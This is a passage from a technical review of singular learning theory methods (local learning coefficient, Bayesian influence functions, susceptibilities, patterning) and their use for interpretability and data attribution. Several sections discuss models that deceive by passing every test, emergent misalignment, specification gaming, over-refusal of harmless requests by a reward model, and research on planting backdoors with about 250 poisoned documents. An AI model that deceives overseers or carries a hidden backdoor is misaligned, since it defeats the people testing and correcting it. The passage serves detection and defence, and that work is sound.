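The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a single path, often over the same examples many times. Murfet acknowledged on AXRP that applying the prediction of jumps to training is not rigorously justified, and said he did not expect a proof soon. But in a toy model of superposition, gradient descent did appear to make the choices that the Bayesian theory predicts. He also pointed out that the LLC is meaningful without the theorem, since it describes how the loss changes when the weights are disturbed. He expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic" if changes in the LLC keep matching structure that researchers find by other methods.

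Even for Bayesian learning, the formula is an approximation that omits smaller terms. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory argued that such approximations are common and successful in applied mathematics, and that experiments have to show where they hold. A critic answered that theorists can also work out some cases without experiments, and guessed that in most realistic cases the omitted terms still matter more than λ log n at the point where generalisation begins. In the example with 100 training examples, an omitted term of 9 in favour of the complex solution would reverse the result. Murfet had already conceded on AXRP that one of these terms was "not insignificant" in his toy experiments.

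The same critic would not be surprised if the estimates were far from the true LLC. Murfet doubts that anyone will ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately, but he hopes the LLC depends on features of the posterior that even crude samples capture. He said there was "basically no idea" whether the absolute values were right for language models, and he put more trust in changes over time.

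In November 2026, Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). They first intervened on the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers to find which ones performed the task, so that they could compare the LLC with independent evidence.

Under standard settings, SGLD moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size. None of the 48 sampling runs at each setting ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions, and almost all the estimates were negative. By the paper's calculations, keeping the samples close enough would take a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no effect on where the samples go. So at this scale the usual procedure was not measuring the local shape of the loss.

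A separate set of SGLD runs covered all 154 checkpoints, at a much higher temperature and with a weaker pull towards the trained weights. The samples strayed about as far, but over the whole of training the resulting numbers tracked how well a linear probe could read one of the quantities needed for the task, the distance to the last unmatched bracket, from the model's activity. The correlation was 0.46 after the researchers controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For changes from one checkpoint to the next, it was only 0.02. This counts against Murfet's fallback, because a monitor would need to know when changes happen.

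Ji and colleagues then used a slower and more exact sampler that kept the weights within about a tenth of their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the estimates correlated at 0.64 with the effect of disabling each component. They also correlated at 0.997 with a plain sum of curvatures, so they added almost nothing to what curvature already measures, although the point of singular learning theory is to go beyond curvature. For brackets in natural text, the correlation with the effect of disabling each component dropped to 0.16. These results come from one model and one task, and better samplers may give more useful estimates.

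### Could it warn of a hidden change?

The LLC is attractive for safety because it might detect a change inside a model whose behaviour still looks the same. The ResNet and grokking experiments are evidence that it can distinguish networks whose training losses are nearly identical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also describes this ability. But in both experiments, the networks also behaved differently on new data. A developer worried about deception needs a measure that works even when tests show no difference, because a deceptive model may behave well on every test the developer thinks of.

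Extending the estimator to reinforcement learning could help with that. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does this by replacing the loss with regret (how far the model falls short of the best possible score). To compare models trained under different conditions, it also describes estimating each model's LLC on the same fixed objective.

No published work appears to show that the LLC gives early warning of deception, sabotage or other dangerous behaviour in a model of any size. Scale is not the main obstacle, since Ji and colleagues cite studies that applied the LLC and related susceptibility methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. The clearest findings about how models develop during training, though, come from the 3-million-parameter transformers.

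The LLC may also miss some dangerous changes, because it counts how many directions the data constrains, not how strongly the output depends on them. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, trained to 1, that the model multiplies by a fixed number s. The LLC is 1/2 whatever s is, but the damage from setting the weight to zero grows with s². In Pythia-1B, the version of their measure closest to a count had a correlation of only 0.09 with the growing importance of the bracket-matching components. A harmful circuit that formed early and then grew stronger could go unnoticed in the same way.

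False alarms are also likely, since the LLC can change whenever a model learns something new. The refined LLC can narrow the change down to a part of the network and a kind of data, but someone still has to find out what that part does.

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, would be a good test case. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that models learn the directions responsible for it within a short window of training steps. Researchers could track the LLC through that window and during fine-tuning on equally narrow but harmless data. The LLC would be useful as a warning if it changed before the bad behaviour appeared and did not change in the same way on the harmless data.

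## Bayesian influence functions and influence that changes during training

The random samples used to estimate the local learning coefficient also contain information about individual training examples. If disturbing the weights tends to raise the loss on a training document and the loss on a query together, the model probably relies on some of the same weights for both. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an attribution method, the Bayesian influence function (BIF). The BIF does not require inverting a Hessian, so its score is still defined when the curvature is zero.

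### From one minimum to an average

The classical derivation follows a single minimum as one training example gains weight. The Bayesian one follows a probability distribution over weights. Let training example i count cᵢ times, where cᵢ is normally 1, and let Lᵢ be the loss on it. The distribution gives each setting θ of the weights a probability proportional to

φ(θ) × exp(−c₁L₁(θ) − c₂L₂(θ) − … − cₙLₙ(θ)),

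where φ is a starting distribution. The average query loss, E[Q], is the integral of Q(θ) times this expression, divided by the integral of the expression alone.

Now differentiate E[Q] with respect to cᵢ. The exponential brings down a factor of −Lᵢ in both integrals. The top one contributes −E[LᵢQ] and the bottom one contributes +E[Lᵢ]E[Q], so

BIF = dE[Q]/dcᵢ = −(E[LᵢQ] − E[Lᵢ]E[Q]) = −Cov(Lᵢ, Q).

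The covariance is positive when the two losses tend to rise and fall together. A negative BIF therefore means that giving the example more weight would lower the query loss, so the example supports the behaviour. Koh and Liang's scores use the same sign convention.

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians already knew this identity as the "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife", a tool for analysing Bayesian models. Singular learning theory supplied a reason to avoid the Hessian and a way to apply the identity to one trained network. The method sets φ to a bell curve of strength γ around the trained weights. This gives the local posterior that Lau and colleagues had introduced for the LLC, and the method samples from it with the same SGLD procedure.

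### The data 0, 1 and 5 again

The one-number model from earlier has the data 0, 1 and 5 and a loss of (w − a)²/2 on each data point a. If φ is flat, the distribution over w is a bell curve centred on 2, with a variance of 1/3 because the three losses have a total curvature of 3.

To find the influence of the 5 on a query of 0, write w = 2 + δ. The two losses are then

- on the 5: 4.5 − 3δ + δ²/2
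- on the 0: 2 + 2δ + δ²/2

The terms in δ have a covariance of −3 × 2 × 1/3 = −2. The terms in δ² have a covariance of 1/18, and the mixed terms cancel because the bell curve is symmetric. The total is −1.94, so the BIF is 1.94. The classical score uses only the terms in δ and comes to 2.

The missing 1/18 comes from a change in the bell curve's width. Giving the 5 more weight pulls the centre of the curve towards 5, which raises the loss on the 0 at a rate of 2. But the extra weight also acts like extra data and makes the curve narrower, which lowers the average loss on any query at a rate of 1/18. The classical formula includes only the first effect because it follows a single point, which has no width.

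Like the classical score, the BIF is a slope, so it also misestimates the effect of deleting an example entirely. Removing the 5 lowers the average query loss by 1.79, but the BIF predicts a drop of 1.94.

The gap between the two scores shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 copies of each number, the classical score is 0.002 and the correction is about 0.00000006. The Bayesian version therefore adds almost nothing for a simple model with plenty of data. It can add more when the model fits its examples perfectly. If all three data points were 2, every gradient at the minimum would be zero, and so would every classical score. The BIF would be −1/18, because each example still constrains w.

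The local BIF avoids inverting a matrix, but in a real network its value in flat directions still depends on γ, a number that the researcher picks. Kreer and colleagues show that the first term of the local BIF is the classical score with damping, and that γ is the damping strength. In the three-number example, setting γ to 3 cuts the BIF from 1.94 to 0.99.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm has four steps:

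1. Start from the trained weights and run the model on every training example to be scored and on every query. Record each loss.
2. Take one SGLD step.
3. Repeat the first two steps hundreds of times, usually in several independent chains. Drop the early draws if the losses have not settled.
4. For each pair of example and query, compute the covariance of the two lists of recorded losses and reverse its sign.

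Examples whose losses fluctuate a lot can dominate the covariances, so Kreer and colleagues often use correlations instead, which always lie between −1 and 1.

A language model's loss is a sum over tokens, so the recorded losses can be losses on single tokens, and one run then gives the influence of every token on every other. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links were between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The results were weaker for whole documents. For a query in which an assistant describes its objective function, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC picked out documents with an obvious connection. The BIF's top-ranked documents mostly shared common tokens with the query, including full stops. The researchers searched only 400 sequences, so there may have been no good match.

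### When it costs less than EK-FAC

EK-FAC has to estimate and factor the curvature of each layer before it can score anything. Part of this work grows with the cube of the layer's width, and the stored results took up 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B. EK-FAC can then reuse these results for any number of examples and queries.

The BIF has no such fitting phase, but every draw requires a forward pass, which runs the model without computing gradients, on each scored example and query. Kreer and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With 2,000 draws, the BIF needed 836,000 forward passes. For the largest models they tested, it was about 100 times faster than the other method and used the same amount of GPU memory.

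That workload suited the BIF because EK-FAC fitted its curvature on a million text samples and then scored only 400 sequences. Scoring a million sequences with the same settings would take the BIF two billion forward passes, 2,000 for each. The BIF is therefore more efficient for a small set of suspect documents in a large model, or when the researcher needs token-by-token scores. EK-FAC is more efficient for searching a large corpus, answering many queries, or working with small models, where fitting takes little time. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, it was about five times faster.

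The comparison on large models measured only time and memory. Nobody retrained those models to check whether the faster scores were right.

### Retraining results

Kreer and colleagues checked the scores on smaller models, using the linear datamodelling score. For images, they trained a ResNet-9 classifier on CIFAR-10, retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data, and repeated the experiment five times. The BIF and EK-FAC did about equally well, with the BIF slightly ahead when the set of scored images was small and slightly behind when it was large. Both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK used only one model here and normally averages over several.

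The methods' results varied widely between repetitions but rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence scores in general fail to capture the effect of removing an example. Noise in the retrained models probably contributes, because each subset had only one retrained model, and Vary and colleagues' correction shows how much such noise can lower even a perfect method's score. Training length also differed, since the model used to produce the influence scores went through the data eight times and the retrained models went through it once.

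The language test went worse. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's best score, after a wide search over sampling settings, was 0.110, half that of EK-FAC. Gradient similarity also scored higher than the BIF. This is less surprising given that Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC. Their own pretraining test did not include the BIF, so the case that the BIF matches the best alternatives rests on the image classifier.

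Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it. Ji and colleagues' trouble with SGLD on Pythia-1B makes that explanation plausible, but it does not show that a better sampler would be practical to run. On images, by contrast, the results hardly changed across a wide range of settings, as long as the researchers discarded the early draws and the losses had settled.

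In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Kreer and colleagues list the method's limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and datasets of 50 million tokens, and leave open how to choose the sampling settings. Pretraining now uses trillions of tokens, so a developer would first need some other way to narrow down the documents. But the scored examples do not have to come from the training data, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts the method to flag suspicious inputs to a finished model.

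### Why influence might change sign

The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes gave opposite results on whether an image helped or harmed. When the query was a lemon, for example, oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both results are right at different levels of detail, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder for the network to tell one fruit from another.

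A network often learns such broad distinctions before fine ones, so the same image could help early in training and harm later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a prediction of this kind from singular learning theory. Recall that a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a complex one as data accumulates. During the switch, its probability is split between the two. If p is the share on the new solution, the covariance of two losses is

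average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) × (change in the example's loss) × (change in the query's loss),

where each change is the difference in average loss between the old solution and the new one.

Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.1, and the switch lowers the example's loss by 1 and raises the query's by 1. Before the switch, p is 0 and the BIF is −0.1, so the example helps. Halfway through, p is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the BIF is 0.15 and the example harms. After the switch, the BIF returns to −0.1. The sign change would be permanent if the covariance within the new solution were negative instead.

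The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the probability is evenly split between the two solutions, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. The peak should be highest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most. Researchers could in principle use these peaks to find transitions and identify the data involved.

This argument has two gaps. The first, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that it describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. The second is that the formula assumes a distribution covering both solutions, whereas the BIF is measured with a local posterior that stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the other solution. The derivation is therefore better evidence that influence could change sign than that the BIF will detect the change.

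### A network that learns animals before dogs

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. Such a network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Theorists have exact formulas for its training, so the researchers could also calculate influence without sampling.

Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example harmed its predictions for the sparrow. The influence peaked around when the network's internal representations of the two groups split.

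To check this, the researchers removed one item, retrained the network, and compared its loss on the other items with the original network's loss throughout training. The curves had much the same shape as those from the BIF and from the exact formulas. The team tried many sampler settings and showed the ones that matched retraining best, which weakens the agreement as evidence for the BIF. But the exact formulas involved no sampler, so the sampler settings can't explain the change of sign. Classical influence functions with damping, computed at each stage of training, also showed the change.

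In another experiment, they left the dog out for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in a run of 10,000. Leaving it out around pass 3,000 harmed the network's performance on the cat most, and leaving it out around pass 6,000 improved it most. These times matched the low and high points of the measured influence. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. The researchers measured the loss only during those 100 passes, so the experiment shows that an example's immediate effect depends on when the network trains on it, but not whether the finished network would be any different.

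### Brackets and repeated text

The evidence from language models comes mainly from Pythia-14M. Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into groups such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and induction tokens, which repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. They computed the average influence between groups at a series of checkpoints.

Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among induction tokens began to change at around step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then weakened. Earlier research on circuits in Pythia models found a similar rise and fall in the induction circuit. This agreement is useful because the circuit research did not rely on influence scores.

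The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition clearly, so the researchers trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Different sequences shared no tokens, so any link between them had to come from the repetition. The correlation between the losses on the second halves rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the correlations involving the first halves stayed low.

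The BIF found the right transition, but the standard measure of induction in attention heads started to rise slightly before the correlation did. The BIF's advantage would be in finding transitions that nobody has designed a test for, but in this experiment the researchers already knew what to look for.

They also ran a causal check on a 3-million-parameter transformer. Giving induction tokens extra weight sped up or disrupted the formation of induction heads, depending on when they applied it. They did not retrain a model without brackets, so they showed the reversal between opening and closing brackets only in the scores. The sampling settings seemed to make little difference to the overall pattern in Pythia-14M, but they compared only four combinations.

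### What a score from the finished model leaves out

Most attribution methods compute their scores once, from the final weights. In the animal network, a score taken late in training would show the dog harming predictions for the sparrow. A developer who wanted better predictions for sparrows might then remove the dog from the training data, even though it had helped earlier, while the network was learning what animals have in common. A score that correctly describes the nearly finished network could therefore be a poor guide to choosing data for the next training run.

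*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that a score based only on the final weights must be the same for identical examples, even if they appeared at different points in training. The paper instead measures how the result of a particular run would change if one example were missing from one step. By this measure, data from the early and late stages affected the final model most, which suggests that developers could save computation by selecting data more carefully at those stages and less carefully in between.

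That work did not need singular learning theory. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* traces the approach to Hara and colleagues, who had already, in 2019, defined the influence of an example at a single training step. Lee and colleagues explained when influence should change and linked those changes to the stages of learning.

TracIn adds up an example's effects over many checkpoints, but effects with opposite signs can cancel. If the dog lowers the sparrow's loss by 3 early on and raises it by 3 later, the total is zero, and the dog would look irrelevant. A developer may still be able to use that total to decide whether to leave a document out of the whole run, but not to decide when to show the document or to find which data first gave the model a habit.

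A series of BIF scores does not fully answer those questions either. Each score describes how the model at one checkpoint would change if an example were given slightly more weight, even if training has not reached that example yet. It does not track how that change would affect the finished model. Repeating the calculation at each checkpoint also multiplies the computation required. Lee and colleagues kept this manageable in Pythia-14M by using only 600 sequences of 55 tokens each, a total of 33,000 tokens.

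## Susceptibilities: reading structure and choosing data to change it

The Bayesian influence function measures how a small change in the data would affect the loss on a query. A susceptibility measures the same kind of effect on any quantity that depends on the weights. Researchers mostly use susceptibilities to find out which parts of a model, such as single attention heads, respond to which kinds of data.

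### Shifting the data towards code

Suppose computer code took the place of a share h of the training text. The new data would be

(1 − h) × original data + h × code.

Each value of h gives a slightly different local posterior, and so a different average for the chosen quantity. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes as h rises from zero, divided by the constant nβ. The covariance identity behind the BIF makes it possible to estimate the susceptibility from samples drawn around the original model, without training a model on the mixture.

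For an attention head, the quantity usually measured is the rise in loss on ordinary text when SGLD disturbs only that head, as in the refined LLC. Suppose a head has a single weight w, trained to 0, and its loss is w² on ordinary text and 3w² on code. If code makes up 10% of the data, the loss becomes 1.2w². This narrower valley keeps the samples closer to 0, so the average of w², which is the rise in loss on ordinary text, falls by 17%. The susceptibility is the slope at 0% code, so it gives a linear estimate of 20%. It is negative because code constrains the head more tightly than ordinary text does, as we would expect if the model relied on that head to predict code.

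Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this measurement in *Structural Inference* and also applied it to single tokens in context. After subtracting each head's average, they interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it works against the token. This interpretation is not a theorem, and when they compared it with an existing way of identifying neurons that suppress outputs, they found no simple relation.

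### Finding groups in a table of responses

Researchers put the responses in a table with one row per token and one column per head, then look for patterns that many rows share. In this example, the numbers are invented:

| Token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a repeated phrase | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Word ending | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Word start | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
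| Space | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) plus a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1). The first row is five times the first pattern minus the second. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding such patterns, would attribute 98% of the variation to the first and 2% to the second. But only the second separates A and B from C and D, and it suggests that A and B do more to predict repeated phrases.

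Baker and colleagues built such tables for a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They shifted the data towards 13 parts of the Pile, a public text collection that includes patents, legal opinions and emails, and towards a separate collection of code. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each source and analysed the two layers separately:

| Pattern | Share of variation, first / second layer | Tokens that stand out | Heads |
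|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% / 99.1% | Word endings against word starts and spaces | All alike |
| 2 | 1.8% / 0.4% | Repeated token pairs against word endings | Induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.7% / 0.1% | Closing brackets | Bracket-matching heads and a few others |

The patterns could be checked against the heads' roles, which the earlier refined-LLC study of the same network had identified partly by disabling heads. The second pattern separated all five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in each of the four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. That is good evidence that the pattern, though faint, is not just noise. The third pattern matched the known roles less closely, since only three of the five heads on one side were known bracket-matchers. It would be hard to interpret in an unfamiliar model with no list of roles to compare against.

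Each head needs its own sampling run, which makes the method expensive. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 on one of Pythia-1.4B. Measuring heads one at a time can also miss their joint effect. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that disabling all eight heads of the first layer together did far more damage than the sum of the effects of disabling each one separately. During training, the summed curvature of the eight heads tracked changes in their separate effects (correlation 0.71) but not in their joint effect (0.03). They measured curvature, not susceptibilities, but a table of susceptibilities with one column per head could also miss joint effects.

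### From 16 heads to 510 clusters

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compare the method to how chemists infer a molecule's structure from the light it absorbs. They computed the responses of Pythia-14M's attention heads to 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar responses, and found 510 groups with few links to tokens outside the group.

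The clusters depend on what a token does as well as on which token it is. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and the variables h, u and y share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, one theme covered more than 90% of the examples.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by splitting the data distribution into patterns, each linking certain contexts to certain continuations. A token's response is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons get similar responses. But tokens that follow their contexts for different reasons can also cluster together if the model has not learned what distinguishes them.

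As a check, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, so it is hard to say whether half is a high proportion.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. In models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster were still more closely linked than random sets of tokens. But a direct search for clusters in these larger models found only 241 to 358. A larger model should have learned more patterns, so the drop probably comes from noisier sampling and the difficulty of measuring distances in a table with more columns. The clusters are mostly about grammar, punctuation, code and mathematical notation. A developer looking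 for dishonesty would need the method to find much more abstract patterns, and Gordon and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on frontier models.

### Running the measurement backwards

If the table predicts how the model responds to a change in the data, a researcher can start from a wanted response and solve for the change. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning. With χ for the table (now with one row per measured quantity), the two directions are

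response = χ × data change

data change = χ† × wanted response,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change that does the job.

Suppose quantity A responds by 3, 4 and 0 to a unit of extra weight on each of three kinds of text, and quantity B by 0, 1 and 1. The smallest change in the weights that raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged is +3/17, +2/17 and −2/17. A then rises by 9/17 + 8/17 = 1. The third kind of text has no effect on A, but reducing its weight cancels the effect on B of adding weight to the second.

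The calculation assumes small changes and a response averaged over the local posterior, but real training takes large steps along one path. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that the susceptibility framework doesn't address whether a response is reproducible when training continues. In a one-layer transformer, he briefly tripled the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and the effect on test loss 500 steps later was highly reproducible. That experiment changed only the optimizer, but Wang and Murfet tested changes to the data by retraining.

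**The induction circuit.** In the 3-million-parameter transformer, Wang and Murfet targeted the second pattern in the table. They scored each training token by how strongly it matched the pattern, then multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. The models trained with 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified models usually had one.

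The effect was in the right direction every time, but this circuit was an easy target. A circuit that exploits repetition is unlikely to form if training ignores repetition, and a plain search for repeated token pairs might have produced similar weights. Setting the weight to 0 also had side effects on the heads' responses to word parts, numbers and opening brackets.

The second experiment is closer to the problem that worries safety researchers, in which two models agree on all the training data but differ elsewhere. Small transformers learned to say whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. On the omitted strings, a nesting model scores close to 1 and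 a counting model close to 0.

Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the free-energy formula says that a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC in 30 models that ranged from counting to nesting. Two kinds of string stood out, and they generated more of each. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of either kind. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data never showed a model which rule was right. The researchers then trained 100 models on each dataset:

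| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went the predicted way, and the first was nearly total. The first also came about as planned, by raising the LLC of the nesting models and barely changing that of the counting models. The "almost equal" strings, used for the second shift, should have raised the LLC of the counting models, but the LLC fell in every model, and most in the nesting ones. The second shift therefore didn't happen by the predicted mechanism, perhaps because the change was too large for a linear prediction. A developer who relied on such a prediction without retraining many models would not know whether the predicted mechanism had produced the result.

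### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet took patterning beyond laboratory scale by applying it to a reward model. Reward models guide the training of other models and tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The team trained theirs from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers, and measured how each pair affected the model's loss on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Easy part, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted; in the Normal part, the two answers match in style; and in the Hard part, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

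The team asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, computed a weight for every pair, and retrained. A second version set separate targets for five subjects, which made 15 in all. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Original data | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
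| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The 14-point gain on Hard is about as large as the best published result for SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features without retraining. Weighting the pairs by length alone did much worse. But accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The test also favored the method, because the team took both the targets and the main score from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings.

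The most useful result for safety came from tracing most of a side effect to one kind of training pair. With three targets, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy questions that test whether a model wrongly prefers refusing a harmless request. Wang and colleagues looked through the weights and found 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. About a quarter had negative weights, which the team implemented by swapping the better and worse answers. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 and retraining cut the loss of accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard. Developers could use the same steps to trace other side effects.

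Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, but the weights could be reused. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

This experiment measured benchmark losses and did not read or target any internal structure, so its scores were essentially Bayesian influence functions. Comparing them with weights from EK-FAC would show whether the Bayesian version is worth the compute. The changes were also far too large for the linear theory, which Wang and colleagues say supplied only a direction. The direction still worked, but the evidence for that is experimental.

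### What alignment training would require

Wang and Murfet hope that patterning could prevent harmful structures, such as those behind specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose), and make a model's constraints more robust. So far, researchers have demonstrated control over internal structure only in the 3-million-parameter transformer and the bracket models. For now, patterning offers developers a way to correct a bias they can already measure and to look for the training examples responsible.

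Patterning is harder to apply to a hidden trait because there may be no measure of the trait to target. In the bracket task, the researchers had models that followed each rule and a test that told them apart. For deception, patterning would need the same kind of measure as a warning based on the LLC, and nobody has one yet.

The sampling would also have to be accurate enough in large models, which it was not under standard settings in Pythia-1B. And the measurements would have to stay valid throughout training. Patterning has so far fixed the weights of training examples before training starts, although an example's influence can change sign during training. Wang and Murfet want to adjust the data as training proceeds, which would mean repeating the most compute-intensive step at many checkpoints.

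## Finding poisoned and backdoored training examples

Patterning can correct a trait only if developers can measure it, so an attacker has reason to plant one they cannot measure. Someone who can add text to a model's training data can poison it by including examples that teach the model an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, the model has a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model will probably pass them.

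The defender has to find a few planted examples in a very large collection of text, usually without knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one. Attribution looks well suited to this because the planted examples may be the backdoor's only source.

### How few documents it takes

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. In a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion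 or 13 billion parameters. The training sets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was not protected by training on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. During fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

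Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very dangerous, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers have to choose their documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The size of this advantage depends on how well the inspection works.

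### Working back from the behaviour

Attribution can serve as a kind of forensics:

1. Someone sees the model misbehave and records the prompt and the response.
2. The defender uses that response as the query.
3. An attribution method ranks the training examples by their contribution to it.
4. The defender removes the top-ranked examples and retrains the model.
5. The defender checks that the behaviour has gone and that the model otherwise works as before.

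In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B, the whole procedure nearly eliminated the attack. Removing all the poisoned examples and nothing else gave almost the same result. The ranking missed about 80 of the 500 poisoned examples, which stayed in the training data. These were apparently too few to sustain the backdoor, so a defender may not have to find every poisoned example.

But the procedure can't start until someone has seen the behaviour. When Li and colleagues used queries that did not match the backdoor's triggered wrong answer, no measure of the behaviour gave an AUPRC above 0.31, compared with TracIn's earlier 0.87, and most did little better than random selection. So a defender who has only the model's normal outputs can't expect the ranking to find the poisoned examples. Users will probably report a common fault eventually, but a backdoor can go unnoticed until the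 attacker uses it.

### Why similar texts defeat gradients

Even with the right query, many attribution methods fail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction examples, of which they had poisoned 5%. The poisoned examples taught the model to change the sentiment of its answers when a trigger was present, and the backdoor worked in over 99% of tests. In a second experiment, the planted examples were openly harmful answers. The table gives the range of AUPRC over the three models, where random selection would score about 0.05:

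| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
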